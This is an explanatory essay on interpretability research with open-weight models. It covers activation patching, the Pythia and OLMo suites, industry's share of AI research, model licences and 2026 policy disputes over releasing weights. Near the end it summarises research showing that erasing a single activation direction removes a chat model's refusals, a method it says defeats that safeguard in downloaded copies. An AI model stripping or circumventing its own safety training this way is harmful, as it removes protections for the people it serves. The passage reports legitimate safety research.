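# Interpretability research on open-weight models outside the frontier AI companies

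## Why interpretability needs model weights, and how far AI research has moved into companies

Interpretability is research that explains why a neural network behaves as it does, mainly by examining the computations inside it. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the model predicts text well. Engineers design that process, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a widening gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

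Closing that gap requires access to the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and run it on their own hardware. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, where outsiders send it text and receive text back. Since 2023, universities, nonprofits and independent researchers have done much of the interpretability work on open-weight models. Over roughly the same period, much other AI research has moved towards companies, especially frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Interpretability may therefore be an exception to this trend.

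### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. The numbers at each layer are called activations. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next. The model's weights stay fixed after training, while its activations change with the input.

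The simplest way to study activations is to look at them. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in the mid-2010s examined the units of older text-processing networks one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. A probe makes this search systematic. The researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves the activations from one layer, labels each sentence with some property (such as whether its subject is plural) and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the information is present at that layer. This kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019.

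A successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information. It might recover plurality from activations that have no effect on anything later in the network. To test this, researchers change an activation during a run and see whether the output changes. They can set the activation to zero, or add a chosen direction to it to push the model's behaviour one way, which is called steering. A more controlled method, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another.

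### One sentence in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and at UC Berkeley. OpenAI had released GPT-2 small in 2019. The model is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones.

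GPT-2 small is good at this. Over 100,000 such sentences it scored the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time. The main measure was the logit difference:

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

The logit for Mary exceeded the logit for John by 3.56 on average. Models convert logits to probabilities by exponentiation, so a difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

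Now for the patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out a general procedure, and applied to this sentence it goes as follows:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave a drink to" in its second half, so that the right answer becomes John.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
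3. Run the corrupted prompt and record LD, which should now be negative, because John outscores Mary.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single attention head at the last word, with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.
5. Record LD again. The patching effect is the patched LD minus the corrupted LD.
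6. Repeat for the other heads.

As an invented example, if the logit difference (LD) is +3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and patching one head raises the corrupted value to −1.5, that head has restored 2 of the 7 points. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this metric partly because it can also reveal components that work against the right answer.

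Copying an activation from the clean run to the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If the behaviour requires two components together, restoring either one alone achieves nothing, but breaking either one ruins the output. If either component can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one is enough, and breaking one has no effect. Patching also reveals only what differs between the prompts. Both sentences here are in English and involve a store and two names, so parts of the model that handle those facts won't show up.

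Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, in which the altered activation reaches only selected later components. They took replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, and worked backwards from the output. Replacing any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads attended mostly to Mary, and they appeared to copy whichever name they attended to. In a separate test, that name was among the model's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers named them Name Mover Heads. Working back another step, they found four heads that reduce the attention Name Mover Heads pay to John, and before those, heads that detect that John has already appeared. Together, these heads let the model find the names, discard the repeated one and output the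 one that remains. The full circuit has 26 heads.

This is still an incomplete account of one sentence pattern. When the researchers disabled the Name Movers, other heads that don't normally do this job took it over, which makes the original heads look less important than they are. Two heads pushed towards the wrong answer, and the researchers could only guess why. The circuit also failed the hardest of their tests. They did not study the MLPs, the other main component of each layer, even though the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. People still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the cases GPT-2 small gets wrong, and reports that the model's accuracy is 79.7%. This is well below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported, presumably because they asked only which of the two names scored higher.

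For the 2022 experiment, the researchers had to save activations, overwrite them in the middle of a run and read off exact scores for two particular words. The copying test also involved multiplying by the heads' own weight matrices. Someone using a chatbot in a browser can only type in both prompts and read the replies.

### What each kind of access allows

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, generalise this point. They go through the kinds of claim that researchers make about language models and ask what access each one needs. Their conclusions, slightly reworded, are these:

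| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Generate a solution that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes |

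"Only in principle" reflects three problems. The first is that companies update closed models, sometimes without notice, and retire old ones. For example, on a test of recognising prime numbers, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can rerun the GPT-3.5 comparison because both versions are no longer available.

Michaelov and colleagues call the second problem credit assignment. A commercial chatbot is a language model plus hidden instructions, filters and perhaps a web search or a calculator, and an outsider cannot tell which part produced a given answer. Correct arithmetic, for example, may come from the calculator rather than the model.

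The third problem is that closed models return little besides text. Some interfaces also supply probabilities for the words the model produced, but comparing Mary with John on every prompt requires the full distribution.

A company could fix the first two problems by guaranteeing access to dated versions and hosting the bare model without the product around it. That wouldn't help with mechanistic claims, because a closed model by definition exposes no activations, and Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that offers them.

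Even a clever set of prompts can only suggest which mechanism a model uses, not confirm it, because different parts of the network can produce the same answer. For example, when the Name Movers in GPT-2 small are disabled, the model can still favour Mary by using its backup heads. Only someone who can look inside the model can distinguish this from the case where the Name Movers produce the answer.

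All this applies only to outsiders. An OpenAI employee with access to the weights can patch activations in OpenAI's latest model. Staff at AI companies study their own closed models mechanistically, but others have to take the findings largely on trust.

The table lists "Sometimes" because a model's final weights show only the result of training. Researchers need checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, to find out when the Name Movers formed, and they need the training data to find out which texts taught the model to track repeated names. A fully open model comes with its data and training code, and often with checkpoints. Michaelov and colleagues list Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as the main examples. (Arnett works at EleutherAI, the nonprofit behind Pythia, though the argument doesn't depend on that.) They also concede that running an open-weight model, though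 it is free to download, can take considerable hardware and skill.

### How much AI research happens in companies

The standard account of the shift towards companies is a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from MIT IDE, where two of them worked, lists the three inputs to AI research that industry had come to dominate: computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. Most of the article's figures end in 2020 or 2021 and are now dated. More recent figures exist for some measures, but they do not all show the same trend.

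Universities still publish far more AI papers than companies do. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to academia and 11.5% to industry, excluding those with no known affiliation. Companies have a larger presence at selective conferences. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, a follow-up to the *Science* article, reports that 38% of papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 had at least one company author, up from 22% in 2000. The two figures are compatible because the second includes any paper with even one company author and leaves out most of the journals in which academics publish.

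Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 20,549 papers from two large conferences and found 1,919 with both university and company authors. The proportion of joint papers rose from 2018 until 2020 or 2021 and then fell. Academics led most of the joint papers.

Company papers are more likely than academic ones to be highly cited, or were until recently. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that 2015 papers by company-only teams were about 74% more likely than those by university-only teams to be among the most-cited tenth five years later. Chow and Poon found a similar pattern in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a student project at the University of Hong Kong that covered nearly 400,000 papers from 2010 to 2021. Company papers had a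 19.3% chance of reaching the top tenth, compared with 15.4% for joint papers and 9.4% for academic ones. The studies disagree on whether company papers also do more to redirect later research. Liang and colleagues found that they do on average, while Chow and Poon found academic papers somewhat more common among those that redirected it most.

According to Stanford HAI's latest figures, industry alone produced 6 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, down from 17 in 2021. Company researchers must still have worked on other papers in the 2024 list with people outside industry, because Google's name is on seven papers and Microsoft's is on five. Companies may now publish less of their best work, but the count isn't enough to establish that, and papers from 2024 are still gathering citations.

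Leading models clearly come mostly from industry. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the AI Index, 87 came from industry, 5 from companies and universities together, and 1 from a university. OpenAI alone made 19. The research group Epoch AI selected the models, so the list is not exhaustive, but any reasonable selection would give much the same result. According to Brookings, industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

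Companies made 45 of the 95 notable models available through an API, and developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95. But the second most common form of release was open weights with no restrictions on use. Most of those open-weight models very probably come from companies too, since companies build most notable models.

Compute is harder to divide by sector. Brookings reports that in 2021 industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, and that Canada's public computing platform for researchers could meet only 20% of the demand for graphics processors, the chips used for training. The gap has probably widened since then. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and attributes the growth to big cloud companies' data centres and demand for training frontier models.

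Brookings puts the share of new AI PhDs going into industry at 21% in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) quotes an AI Index series in which industry and academia each took around 41% of new AI PhDs in 2011. By 2022, 70.7% went to industry and 20.0% stayed in academia. These figures show where graduates go first, not where the field's researchers work as a whole, though so many graduates going to industry will change that too before long.

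### Why interpretability might be an exception

Companies lead in research that involves building large models because universities cannot afford the compute, data and people it takes. Interpretability research starts with a trained model, so once a company releases a model's weights, a doctoral student can study the result of a training run that no university could have funded. The data requirements are often trivial as well. For example, Wang and colleagues generated all their sentences from 15 templates. The hypothesis is that interpretability has avoided the general concentration of AI research in companies because downloadable weights remove the main barrier to entry.

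Universities write about two-thirds of all AI papers, so finding that outsiders write most interpretability papers would not show that interpretability is unusual. Interpretability would be an exception only if outsiders led in areas where companies usually lead, for instance in the most-cited work, in inventing methods or in studying large and capable models. Showing that outsiders' share is rising would also require comparable counts over several years, since the number of outside papers can grow while their share falls.

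There are also reasons to expect the hypothesis to be only partly true. Free weights don't stop companies from hiring the people who know how to study them. GPT-2 small runs on a laptop, but the largest open-weight models need many processors, and some of the tools for reading activations are expensive to train even when the model is free. Outside researchers also depend on companies continuing to publish weights, and can study only the models that companies choose to release.

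## Pythia: a family of models built to be studied

In early 2023, few public models came with the checkpoints and data needed to trace how mechanisms such as Name Mover Heads form. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) compares the model families that researchers commonly used by the number of checkpoints available for every model in the family. Meta's OPT had 2, BLOOM had 8, GPT-Neo had 30, and the Pythia family, which the paper introduced, has 154.

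EleutherAI, a nonprofit that grew out of an online group of volunteers, led the project. Some of the team worked at universities or companies, including Stability AI, the start-up behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI also supplied the computing power for training.

### One recipe at eight sizes

The Pythia models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, for a total of 16 models. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens, in 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. The team saved the weights before the first step, after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then after every 1,000 steps.

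Training every size the same way lets researchers study the effect of size alone. Researchers had often treated the GPT-Neo models as a family, but these differed in their training data and its order, so a difference between a small and a large model could have several causes. Biderman and colleagues kept their design uniform even where they expected it to hurt the small models. When they noticed that batch sizes and learning-rate schedules differed slightly between models, they retrained the whole suite.

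The team also trained every model on the same text in the same order and published a tool that reconstructs each batch. A researcher can therefore pick a document, find the training step that used it, and compare the checkpoints saved before and after that step.

The checkpoints also make experiments possible. A researcher can resume training from an earlier checkpoint on altered data and use the original model as the control.

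Training one copy of all eight sizes took 136,070 hours on Nvidia A100 processors, more than half of them for the largest model. With two versions of the data and the retraining, the total was 544,280 hours. Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 repeat runs would cost about $10 million. At that rate, one copy of the suite cost around $400,000 and the whole project around $1.6 million, which few university groups could have paid without a sponsor.

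### What the training record made possible

The original paper reports three experiments. One tested whether models memorise more of the text they see late in training, as several members of the team expected because the models have had less time to absorb it. The team gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. The memorised sequences did not cluster towards the end of training. In the 12-billion-parameter model, their spacing closely fitted a Poisson process, the pattern of events that occur at random at a constant rate. A developer therefore can't prevent a model from memorising private data by moving that data to the start of training.

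Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used the same models and found that order does matter. They wanted to know how much better a model predicts a batch of text because it trained on that batch. Models improve on all text as training goes on, so the researchers subtracted the improvement on text outside the training data:

effect = (score on the batch now − score just before training on it) − (change in score on unseen text over the same period)

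The score is the log-probability the model gives the text. Suppose it rises from −100 to −90 on the batch and from −100 to −97 on unseen text. Training on the batch then accounts for 7 of the 10 points. By this measure, memorisation depended considerably on a batch's position in the run and on the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. It was also stronger and lasted longer in larger models. These results may be compatible with the original finding that order has little effect, because a batch can become more probable even if the model cannot recite any of it. But the original finding should be read as a claim about exact recitation only.

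In the word-frequency experiment, the team tested whether models do better at arithmetic with numbers that are common in their training data. The prompts asked for sums and products such as 24 times 17, sometimes after a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). For each checkpoint, the team counted how often the first number had appeared in the training data up to that point. The table shows the gap in four-example multiplication accuracy, in percentage points, between the most common tenth of the numbers and the rarest tenth.

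| Training step | 160M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The gap stays small in the two smaller models, which rarely get the answers right, and becomes very large in the other two. Biderman and colleagues describe an abrupt change after step 65,000, but these figures look more gradual, since the largest model already had a 47-point gap by then. The figures also don't prove that frequency improves accuracy, because some common numbers, such as 10, are easier to multiply by. However, the team found a similar relationship on trivia questions, where a difference in difficulty is a less likely explanation.

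The pronoun experiment is the only one of the three that changed the training data. Starting from a checkpoint, the team retrained the last 7% of the run (21 billion tokens) on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They did this for models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and also retrained the 1.4-billion-parameter model with the last 21% changed.

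On WinoBias, which tests whether a model matches pronouns to jobs by stereotype, the altered models gave fewer stereotyped answers at every size. The 6.9-billion model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Bias also fell on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, though those scores were noisy. The models' general ability to predict text barely declined. Because only the pronouns differed between the two versions of the run, researchers can attribute the change in bias to them with some confidence.

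### Whether circuits last

These experiments measured only the models' outputs. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the models' internal circuits. Most circuit research examines one finished model, and they wanted to know whether its conclusions would still hold after further training or in models of a different size. Two of the four researchers were at EleutherAI, and the others were at the University of Amsterdam and Brown University. An OpenAI fellowship supported one of them.

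They chose four tasks that even small models can do: completing the sentence about Mary and John, picking "he" or "she" for a named person, giving a war an end date later than its start date, and matching a verb to its subject. Because patching every connection at every checkpoint would have been too slow, they used an approximation that scores all the connections in a fixed number of passes through the model. They then took the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They found circuits this way in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

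Models of different sizes mostly learned a given task after a similar amount of text. Name Mover Heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training, just before or as the models began to get the Mary and John sentence right.

Individual heads often changed roles after that. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. The researchers measured how much of the work at each stage of the circuit went through the expected types of head. This share was above 70% for the heads that directly favour the right name and generally above 50% for the earlier stages, and it did not shift sharply when heads swapped roles. A list of particular heads may therefore be out of date a few thousand steps later, even though the account of how the model solves the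 task still holds.

The circuits differed somewhat between models. The one in the 160-million-parameter model lacks the duplicate-token heads that detect a repeated name in the larger models. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of words already in the text, which pushes it towards the wrong answer. In Pythia, heads of the same type lower the score of the repeated name, which helps. Tigges and colleagues note that they studied only one family, and that harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways, may not show the same stability.

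They also had only one training run at each size. A run with different starting weights and differently shuffled data might have produced a different circuit. Biderman and colleagues had decided against repeat runs because doing them rigorously would be "ruinously expensive". Two years later, in *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more versions of the small models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, again with computing power from Stability AI. This gave ten runs per size and about 7,000 new checkpoints.

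Most of the runs developed similarly. Accuracy started to improve around step 1,000 whatever the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, followed very similar paths at all five sizes. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had spikes in the training loss and sudden drops in accuracy. Statistics of their weights diverged from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final score reliably, so this is not yet much use as an early warning.

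Runs with similar accuracy still disagreed on many individual questions. On a scale where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance, pairs of runs ended at about 0.5. A conclusion about one Pythia model's answer to a question may therefore not hold for models trained with other seeds. The researchers did not test whether circuits match across seeds, but anyone can now do so with their checkpoints.

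The project also shows how companies draw people away. Hailey Schoelkopf, who trained the original Pythia models, worked on PolyPythias at EleutherAI but was affiliated with Anthropic by the time the paper came out.

### From OLMo to Olmicro

Since 2024 the most prominent maker of fully open language models has been Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, lists seven key fully open releases for research, and four of them are Ai2's. (Lambert helped build OLMo, so this is not a neutral list, but it would be hard to draw up one without Ai2 near the top.)

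Ai2 has tried to make its models strong as well as open. *OLMo* (2024) introduced the first, along with its training data, code, checkpoints and logs. The next generation had up to 32 billion parameters and was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, 20 times as much text as Pythia. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page, the 32-billion-parameter version was the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, two of OpenAI's cheaper models, on a set of academic tests. In its *Olmo 3* announcement in November 2025, Ai2 promised the whole "model flow", meaning every stage of development, with outputs traceable to the training data.

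OLMoTrace, the tool for such tracing, searches the training data for the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur there word for word, and shows the user the documents that contain them. Barez and colleagues call this verbatim attribution. If an answer includes a distinctive phrase that appears on a single web page, the user learns that the phrase did not originate with the model. But a match doesn't show that the page caused the answer, because the model might have produced the same words without it. Other methods try to measure influence by estimating how the weights would change if the training examples were different, which takes much more computation.

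Companies sometimes make fully open models too. In *Instella*, Liu, Wu and their colleagues at the chipmaker AMD (2025) trained one with 3 billion parameters on 128 of AMD's own processors. They adapted Ai2's code and relied heavily on data Ai2 had released.

On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released a direct successor to Pythia. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with their data, code and 1,707 checkpoints. Training has become much quicker. The smallest model takes about a day to train on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 processors, and the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. The largest roughly matches SmolLM3, a fully open model of similar size that trained on more than twice as much text.

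Olmicro probably won't replace Pythia for every purpose. Its models were trained on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens depending on their size, so models of different sizes also differ in their amount of training data. Only a fifth of their layers use full attention and the rest use a recurrent design, so researchers can't simply look for the circuits of attention heads they know from GPT-2 and Pythia.

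Checkpoint spacing also matters. *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026), a study of how models learn to turn activations into word scores, still used Pythia as its main family. It needed several checkpoints around step 1,000, and Olmo 3 has none between the start of training and that step. Olmicro seems to have the same gap, since Ai2 saved its checkpoints every 1,000 steps.

### Whether the models are too weak to matter

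Ai2 points out that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Leading models can do software tasks that take skilled people a day or more. A circuit for choosing between two names in a model like Pythia may not reveal much about how leading models do these tasks.

Pythia's own results partly support this doubt. In the multiplication experiment, word frequency had little effect in models of up to a billion parameters and a larger effect in bigger ones. But Lesci and colleagues could predict memorisation in the larger Pythia models from the smaller ones, and Tigges and colleagues found similar circuits across a 17-fold range of sizes. So some findings carry over to larger models, but it is hard to know in advance which. All of this evidence comes from a single family of models with at most 12 billion parameters.

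Fully open models are no longer so small, though. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) followed the training of Olmo 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and models from Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss family, with up to 70 billion. One experiment put examples with reversed labels in the prompt, such as positive reviews marked as negative, to test whether the models would follow the examples or fall back on memorised patterns. The models switched back and forth between the two during training, while their scores on common datasets stayed stable. An Olmo 3 checkpoint at 4.5 trillion training tokens consistently generalised better than one at 4.9 trillion. Researchers with only the final weights could not have seen this switching.

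Studies of this kind can also require little compute. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) analysed 37 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 20 of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and its main experiments took about six hours of computing on Apple hardware.

Pythia and OLMo are still much weaker than the leading models. The best argument for studying them is that outsiders have no other way to answer some questions about how training shapes a model. Nobody outside Meta can count how often a number appeared in Llama's training data, or rerun the end of Llama's training with different pronouns in the data. Results from Pythia and OLMo may not apply to Claude or GPT, but staff at Anthropic and OpenAI could check, since they have their own data and checkpoints. To study abilities that Pythia lacks, outsiders can use stronger models whose makers have released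 only the weights, as long as the question doesn't require the training record.

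## Llama and its successors: research that depends on companies releasing weights

For about two years, Meta's Llama was the usual choice of outside researchers among models released as weights alone. Meta announced the first version on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use only. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and after that anyone could get the weights without asking Meta.

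In July 2023, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence, which allowed commercial use. Llama 3.1 followed a year later, with up to 405 billion parameters. By Meta's figures, training the largest version took about 31 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. The whole Pythia project took about half a million, on an older and slower chip.

### What outsiders found inside Llama

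An early experiment used Alpaca, a version of the smallest Llama that a Stanford group had trained to follow instructions. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) at Harvard asked whether a model that gives false answers still contains information about which answers are true. They ran true and false answers to a set of misleading questions through the model and trained a probe on each attention head to tell them apart. Then they picked the heads whose probes did best and pushed the output of those heads in the direction associated with truth while the model wrote its own answers. Alpaca's truthfulness score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, but pushing harder makes the answers less helpful.

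In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues from Peking University, MIT and other universities looked for the attention heads that copy facts out of long documents. They hid a sentence in a long unrelated text, asked a question that only this sentence could answer, and scored each head by how often it attended to the word the model was copying. Fewer than 5% of heads were these "retrieval heads". In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 12 of the 1,024 heads played this role whatever the surrounding text. When the researchers disabled the retrieval heads, the model failed to find the sentence and made things up, while disabling random other heads did no such damage. They found retrieval heads in all four model families they tried.

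The best-known result of this kind comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. When they erased the resulting direction from the activations, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. The pattern held in 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, including five Llama models. Arditi was an independent researcher and Obeso was at ETH Zürich, though one of the senior authors worked at Google DeepMind.

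### What the licences allow

Nearly all licences now in use allow researchers to run a model, patch its activations and publish the results, but their other conditions differ. The table draws on the comparison in Lambert's lecture and, for Meta's newest open model, on Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026).

| Models | Licence | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 | MIT | Keep the licence notice |
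| Qwen, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence notice |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | Google's own | Use policy; Google may restrict use remotely |
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | Use policy; "Llama" in the name of any derived model |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Separate agreement for inference services with large revenues |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | Use policy; "Built with Muse" label; separate licence above $20 million a month in revenue |

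The use policies might cause problems for a university, though the revenue conditions will not. Meta's policy for Llama 4 withholds the licence for multimodal models from anyone living in the European Union. Every Llama 4 model is multimodal, so a doctoral student in Amsterdam has no licence to run one. Meta's later policies also forbid users from intentionally removing safety measures, which is what the refusal experiment involved. Meta is unlikely to sue an academic over this, and Lambert notes that courts have tested few of these terms. But a cautious university lawyer could still object to them, whereas the Apache and MIT licences contain no such restrictions.

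Muse Spark Open's licence conditions also cover the model's outputs and anything derived from it, so Lambert finds it unclear whether people can safely use its text as training data. The licence does expressly permit internal research.

### From Llama to Qwen, and from Llama to Muse

Chinese companies have largely replaced Meta as suppliers of open-weight models. In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, Chinese developers made none of the four entries for 2023, two of the four for 2024, five of the six for 2025, and all four for 2026 (through August). The change is sharper in his separate list of open-weight models used for research. Meta made all four entries up to April 2024, and Alibaba has made all three since, each a generation of Qwen.

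Researchers probably settled on Qwen more for its small models than for its strength, since the strongest Chinese models of the period were often DeepSeek's, Zhipu's GLM or Moonshot's Kimi. Qwen3 comes in versions as small as 0.6 billion parameters, which fit on an ordinary graphics card, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion.

Download counts show the same shift, but less sharply. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese developers had about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, while American developers had just under 16%. Much of this traffic comes from businesses and automated systems, so it is only a rough guide to what researchers use. However, Lambert observed in October 2026 that Western models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance.

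Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and critics alleged that its training data contained benchmark answers. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta then bought 49% of the data company Scale AI for $14.3 billion and put Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of AI. Meta's new AI organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without the weights. Selected partners got a private preview through an interface. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made the model even more closed than the products of Meta's rivals.

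Four months later Meta changed course again, releasing Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the Apache licence and promising the weights of a larger one. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the reversal to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses wanting more control over it. According to Fortune, Mark Zuckerberg's accompanying essay presented open American models as the answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot. Interpretability had no visible influence on either decision.

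Meta released the larger model on 15 October. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Lambert places it behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both released over the summer, but well ahead of any earlier American open-weight model. Without it and Beam, from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

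Meta gave the open version extra safety training because people would run it without the filters that surround Meta's own products. Lambert thinks the open version is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with this training added. By the time Meta released it, the company had already moved on to version 1.3 and to a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. A researcher who finds a mechanism behind the open model's refusals therefore can't assume that Meta's products contain it.

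### Threats to the supply in 2026

American policy can cut off American researchers who rely on Chinese models. In June 2026 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and officials took up the matter again.

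They seem to have been considering measures short of a ban. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, lists procurement limits, security warnings and the Entity List. The Entity List formally restricts what Americans supply to a company, so it isn't clear how it would affect a student who downloads free weights. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, adds that a ban on downloadable weights would be nearly impossible to enforce. Universities would probably comply anyway, since many depend on federal grants.

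The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, published by Microsoft as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urges Washington to avoid premature restrictions. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as opposed to researchers and start-ups on this question. OpenAI nevertheless signed the letter over the weekend, as did Google, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). EleutherAI and the interpretability start-up Goodfire also signed. One of the letter's arguments is that open weights help safety by letting many researchers examine how models behave, find their vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

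Anthropic did not sign. In the company's reply, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever seeking a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and praises proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from universities. He worries that developers can hardly add guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He doubts that wide access necessarily helps people building safeguards more than it helps attackers.

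The refusal experiment supports both sides of the debate over releasing weights. Outside researchers used released weights to discover how weak a common safeguard was, which developers needed to know. They also published a method that removes the safeguard from any downloaded copy with little compute.

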